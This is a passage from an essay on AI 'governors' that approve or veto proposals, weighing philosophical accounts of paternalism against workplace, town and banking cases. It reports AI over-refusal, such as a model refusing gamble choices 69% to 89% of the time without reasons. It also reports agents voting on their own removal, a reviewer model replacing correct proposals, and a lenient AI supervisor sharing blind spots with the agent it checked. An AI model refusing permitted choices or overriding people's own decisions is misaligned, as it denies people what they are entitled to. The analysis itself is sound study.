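On this evidence, what an AI approves seems to depend more on the model, its role and the wording of the proposal than on a general habit of deference. Training on human approval can produce such a habit, and the AI judges of student feedback behaved as though they had one. But agents in the fishery refused three quarters of proposals, and one of Ali's reviewers, Mistral, replaced every correct proposal in a test where it could have left them alone. Leniency can also have other causes. Anthropic blamed its lenient AI manager's failures partly on blind spots the manager shared with the agent it supervised, and telling such a manager to be less agreeable wouldn't remove those blind spots.

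None of this evidence comes from an AI acting as a real governor. The judges had no power over anyone, and the fishery's agents were voting on laws that could end their own part in the game. None of these experiments gave one model a final veto, varied only how much its training had rewarded agreement, and counted its errors.

Instructions can change what a model approves. In the harshest setting, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time with one added note and 2.5% of the time with another. Training can also change what a model approves, as the GPT-4o update showed, even when the owner changes nothing. An owner should therefore test a governor again whenever its developer updates the model.

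The owner can test whether presentation sways the governor without knowing which decisions are correct. The owner takes 100 old refund requests and writes each in two ways that differ only in presentation, such as bluntly and politely, or opening with the amount and opening with the customer's story. The governor then decides all 200 without seeing the two versions of any request together. If its answers differ on 20 of the pairs, at least 20 of its 200 decisions were wrong, because the facts were the same and both answers can't be right. A governor that approved everything would also pass this test, so the owner would still need to include some requests that should be refused.

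## When a refusal is paternalism

A governor shouldn't refuse some requests even if they look unwise. Suppose an employee who is owed a week's leave asks to spend it climbing a dangerous mountain, and the shop can easily spare her. Even if her AI manager is right that she might die, it shouldn't refuse for that reason, because the life at risk is her own. Philosophers call such a refusal paternalism, though they disagree about what makes it wrong.

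### What philosophers mean by paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may force an adult to act, or stop him from acting, only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good was a reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him", but not for compelling him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, defines the term more exactly. One person treats another paternalistically by doing something, or failing to do it, if:

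- it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other hasn't consented; and
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values.

Refusing the climber's leave for the sake of her safety meets all three conditions.

Seana Shiffrin instead locates the wrong in distrust of another person's agency. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Shiffrin thinks people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, believing theirs to be better, about that person's interests or anything else that is legitimately that person's to control. They needn't be motivated by any concern for the person's welfare.

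Suppose the manager refuses the leave because the climber's husband would be heartbroken if she died. Dworkin's conditions don't cover this refusal, because its purpose is to protect the husband. Shiffrin, who uses a similar example about a park ranger, would call it paternalism, because whether to climb is still the employee's decision. Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view. But there is a practical reason to apply it to an AI governor, since nearly everyone has a relative who would grieve, and under Dworkin's narrower definition a governor could escape the charge of paternalism just by mentioning one.

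The accounts also differ on refusals to lend money. Suppose an employee asks for a £50 advance on his wages and the AI manager refuses because it thinks he will spend it on drugs. Nobody is entitled to a loan, so it's doubtful that the refusal interferes with his liberty, which Dworkin requires for paternalism. Jonathan Quong, who discusses a similar refusal to a friend, counts it as paternalism because it rests on a low opinion of the friend's ability to run his own life. If the manager refused because the shop was short of cash, none of these philosophers would call it paternalism.

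These accounts depend on why someone refuses, and it isn't clear that a language model has motives in the relevant sense. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, Cornell avoids this problem by arguing that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is. A paternalistic act expresses that the other person can't make good judgements about their own life. An employee whose AI manager turns down a loan "for your own good" can take offence without knowing how the model works inside.

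Sometimes an AI refuses for no discernible reason. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had models choose between a sure option and a gamble, on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI agent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the time when a person stood to benefit and least often when another AI agent did. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Respect for people's right to decide for themselves might explain the first difference, but not the second. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, so the researchers couldn't investigate further. An owner who wants to know whether a governor is being paternalistic therefore has to make it record a reason for each refusal.

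### A test for refusals

Four questions cover most of what these accounts have in common:

1. Whose interests does the proposal affect?
2. Have those people consented?
3. Is the proposer informed and competent?
4. Is the governor refusing for the proposer's good or for someone else's?

A refusal is clearly paternalistic if the proposal affects only the proposer and people who have agreed to it, the proposer is informed and competent, and the governor refuses for the proposer's own good. On Shiffrin's account, it is also paternalistic if the governor refuses only because it trusts its own judgement over the proposer's on a matter that is the proposer's to decide. Paternalistic refusals aren't always wrong. Even the firmest opponents of paternalism in Begon's survey treat it as only presumptively wrong, so the governor would need an unusually good justification.

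It can be hard to say which matters are a person's own. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, suggests a starting list that includes health, education, play, relationships, religion, politics and personal possessions. Sheintul also explains why acting for someone's benefit isn't wrong in itself. Giving a colleague a book for his birthday normally wrongs nobody. But if he has asked people not to, giving him one in the hope that he will learn to enjoy reading takes over a decision that was his. An amendment can also take over a person's decision. If an employee requests evening shifts and her manager changes them to mornings because mornings are better for her sleep, the manager treats her paternalistically, even if she gets all the hours she asked for.

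The question about information comes from Mill's case of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. If there's no way to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the passer-by has to let him go. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. Some philosophers also distinguish mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. They would restrain a man about to jump from a window because he thinks he will float, but not one about to jump because he thinks it's important to be spontaneous.

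A competence requirement is easier to abuse. Begon warns that a threshold for competence can reflect existing mistrust of certain groups. In *On Liberty*, for example, Mill excluded from his principle both children and whole societies he called backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate. An AI governor should presume that adults are competent unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. It shouldn't count the riskiness of a proposal as evidence, because then only cautious people would be judged competent.

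### Four cases

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults votes 600 to 400 to open a river pool without lifeguards, and its AI governor thinks someone will eventually drown. *On Liberty* calls for "perfect freedom" when conduct needn't affect others "unless they like", provided everyone involved is an adult of ordinary understanding. The 400 opponents can stay out of the water, so a veto to protect adult swimmers would be paternalism. That principle doesn't cover children, so the governor could approve the pool on condition that they swim with an adult. If the governor had a lab report of sewage upstream that the voters hadn't seen, it could hold the proposal until they had read the report, but it should approve the pool if they then voted for it again.

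Now suppose the same 600 vote to save money by no longer disinfecting the town's drinking water. Again, only residents bear the risk, but the 400 can't easily avoid it. Mill pointed out that what people call self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest". A veto to protect the 400 isn't paternalism towards the 600, so a governor can't treat a risk as self-chosen merely because only residents bear it.

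A warehouse worker asks an AI manager for permission to drive a forklift for two shifts in a row. Refusing in order to protect people walking on the same floor isn't paternalism, even if it also protects the driver. The owner can check whether this is the real reason by seeing whether the manager still refuses when nobody else is in danger. Suppose the worker offers to spend the second shift alone in the office, updating stock records, and the law allows the hours. If the manager still refuses because the worker will be tired, it is being paternalistic.

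The driver's colleagues might say they accept the risk. Refusing the driver to protect them would then be what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, which restricts one person for the good of others who have consented to the danger. But a colleague afraid of losing shifts may agree without meaning it. A governor should give little weight to consent that people can't safely withhold.

In the third case, an AI agent asks to spend its principal's money. Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to buy her a motorcycle for £3,000, and her bank has an AI governor that must approve large payments. If the governor blocks the payment because the seller looks fraudulent, it acts on information she would want. If it blocks the payment because motorcycles are dangerous, it treats her paternalistically, even though the request came from her agent. The questions about consent, information and competence therefore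 apply to her rather than to the agent. The agent may also have misunderstood her. Stopping the payment would then protect her choice, so the governor should ask her what she wanted.

Consent given in advance can change whether a refusal is paternalistic. If a customer once told her bank to block gambling payments, the bank carries out her own instruction when it refuses to pay a casino, even if the refusal now annoys her. She should be able to cancel the instruction, perhaps after a few days' wait. Similarly, a shop owner who sets up a governor to stop bad refunds has consented to those refusals, so they are rarely paternalistic. That consent doesn't let the governor overrule the owner on matters of taste, such as the shop's furniture.

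Finally, suppose 30 of the 40 flats in a block vote to expel a tenant who plays the drums and hasn't agreed to go. A veto would override 30 informed and competent households, but it wouldn't be paternalism, because it would protect the tenant from them. Mill called this danger the tyranny of the majority. The veto could still be a mistake, since a governor also has to weigh the harm the drumming does to the neighbours. If the residents argued that the tenant would be happier elsewhere, the expulsion itself would be paternalistic.

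A chess club that wants to expel a rude member has a stronger claim, because people may normally choose whom they spend their evenings with, and the member loses much less. The governor could check only that the member had a fair hearing. It should also find out whom a general rule would remove, since voters in the simulated fishery were far more willing to back removals that would take effect later.

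### Whether a veto can wrong an AI agent

Most people would probably agree that a refund agent has no affairs of its own for a governor to interfere with. It has no body, family or religion, and it spends the owner's money on the owner's behalf. On this view, a wrongful veto may cost the owner money or override the owner's choice, but it can't wrong the agent. Mill's principle doesn't apply to the agent either, since it covers only human beings with mature faculties.

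Others think some AI systems may have interests. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) studies when language models choose to leave a conversation, which it treats as possibly relevant to their welfare. These choices are hard to interpret. One model refused to help cover up evidence of a bomb in a crowded building but stayed in the conversation, which the paper attributes to the chance of talking the user out of it, so staying doesn't show that a model is content. In interviews, models altered to stop them refusing requests tended to describe themselves as tools, but what a model says about itself depends heavily on its training.

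Even if an agent had interests, a veto wouldn't necessarily be paternalistic. The agent would also need some claim to decide for itself. A dog has interests, but few people think it has a right to decide about its own vaccinations. The manager would also have to be acting for the agent's good. If an agent asks to end a conversation with an abusive customer and the manager refuses because it wants the sale, the refusal might harm the agent, but it isn't meant for the agent's good. Ending the conversation to spare an agent that had asked to continue would be closer to paternalism. An owner who is unsure about all this could let agents leave abusive conversations, and would usually lose little by doing so.

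One line of research gives AI agents an autonomy score. In a simulation described in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a language model wrote plans for persuading 80 simulated agents to cooperate. The agents were simple formulas, not language models. At each of ten points, a governance system considered six candidate plans, rejected any that were too intense, relied on fear, or made exaggerated or misleading claims, and chose one of the rest. The system filters attempts to influence agents, not proposals from them, so it works more like an advertising regulator than an AI governor.

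The paper defines autonomy as

*A* = 1 − 0.18 × average of (exposure × susceptibility),

kept between 0 and 1. Exposure is how much influence an agent has accumulated, and susceptibility is how easily it is swayed. The system rejected 23 of the 60 candidates, or 38.3%. Cooperation was 0.770 with the system and 0.873 when nothing restrained the persuasion, while autonomy was 0.985 with it and 0.867 without.

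The trade-off between cooperation and autonomy is largely built into the model. Exposure multiplied by susceptibility raises an agent's chance of cooperating and lowers its autonomy score, so anything that reduces persuasion will lower cooperation and raise autonomy. The system also reduced the strength of the plans it approved by 30% and made their effects fade faster.

A follow-up, *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026), used 30 agents whose language models could react against a message. Its autonomy score fell by 0.35 times the share of agents persuaded and 0.15 times the share that reacted against the message. Autonomy was lower with the filter (0.728) than without it (0.856), reversing the earlier result. Working backwards from the formula gives persuasion rates of about 64% for the filtered messages, which were factual, and about 23%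 for the misleading ones.

The formula therefore counts being convinced by a true statement as a loss of autonomy, whereas Mill thought that reasoning with people left them free. An owner couldn't use either score to judge whether a governor's vetoes are paternalistic, but could count how many refused proposals affected only the proposer and people who had agreed.

### What changes when the governor is an AI

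One quirk in a widely used model can affect thousands of towns and workplaces at once, but uniform judgement also makes refusals less insulting. According to *paternalism as insult* (2014), a blog post about Cornell's theory, a seat-belt law for everyone is much less insulting than higher fines for ethnic groups that wear seat belts less often. Likewise, a governor that refuses every unguarded pool insults a town less than one that refuses only that town's pool because it doesn't trust the residents to be safe.

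But uniform judgement also makes mistakes harder to discover. Suppose 1,000 towns each propose a pool that they ought to be allowed to open, and each town has its own reviewer with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If the reviewers err independently, about 100 towns will be refused, and they can point to the other 900 when they ask again. If all the towns rely on one model with the same 10% chance of being wrong about such pools, the average number of wrongful refusals is still 100. But there is a 10% chance that no town gets a pool, and then no town gains the experience that would expose the mistake.

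An AI governor may also be so persuasive that it rarely has to refuse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. Employees who treated an AI manager this way would withdraw any request it disapproved of, and it would have hardly any vetoes on record. Begon describes George Tsai's argument that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic if it pre-empts their own thinking. A governor could reduce this risk by stating its concern once, after the proposer has explained what they want.

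Still, approving a harmful proposal can also fail the governed. If the town's governor knew about the sewage and approved the pool without mentioning it, the swimmers could fairly blame the governor for their illness. Some critics of soft paternalism argue that respect for autonomy is a reason to stop people from destroying their own, even voluntarily. Mill wouldn't have let people sell themselves into slavery. By the same reasoning, if the town voted to hand all its future decisions to the AI governor permanently, the governor should refuse.

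People may also want protection from some of their own mistakes. Dworkin discusses the idea that paternalism is justified when we would all agree to it with suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, we might agree to compulsory seat belts because we know we undervalue future benefits. A town can ask for actual agreement by voting on which of its own future mistakes the governor should block, and it can review the list every year.

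### Warnings, delays, reasons and trials

A governor that is worried about the river pool could approve it and put up a warning. This interferes least, because anyone who reads the sign can still swim. But the wording can affect their choice. Dworkin notes that people are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. A governor that writes its own warnings could steer people while appearing only to inform them, so the owner should have it give both figures.

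*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends a slightly stronger safeguard for AI systems that handle brain data. The AI would warn the user or suggest a less invasive option, then go ahead if the user showed genuine understanding. A governor following this rule could endlessly decide that the proposer hasn't understood. An owner could prevent this by fixing the standard beforehand, for instance by counting a correct answer about the main risk as enough.

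Delay restricts people more than a warning does. It makes sense when the proposer may lack a fact, as in Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, or when someone is making a permanent decision while angry. It also needs a deadline, since delaying the pool until October would amount to refusing it for the summer.

Asking for reasons can uncover a misunderstanding or a risk to somebody else. But when a decision is the proposer's own, the governor has to accept "because I want to" as an answer. The climber shouldn't have to persuade her manager that mountains are worth the danger. The governor, however, should always explain itself. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), summarising earlier studies of chatbots, reports that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare refusals, though this preference doesn't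 show whether the refusals were right.

A trial period, such as a month of late music, is suitable only if the harm can be undone and the trial lasts long enough for the harm to show up. Suppose the pool would cause one drowning every ten summers, and each summer lasts three months. A one-month trial would then pass without a drowning about 97% of the time. The town would learn a good deal about litter and noise, but almost nothing about the risk that worried the governor.
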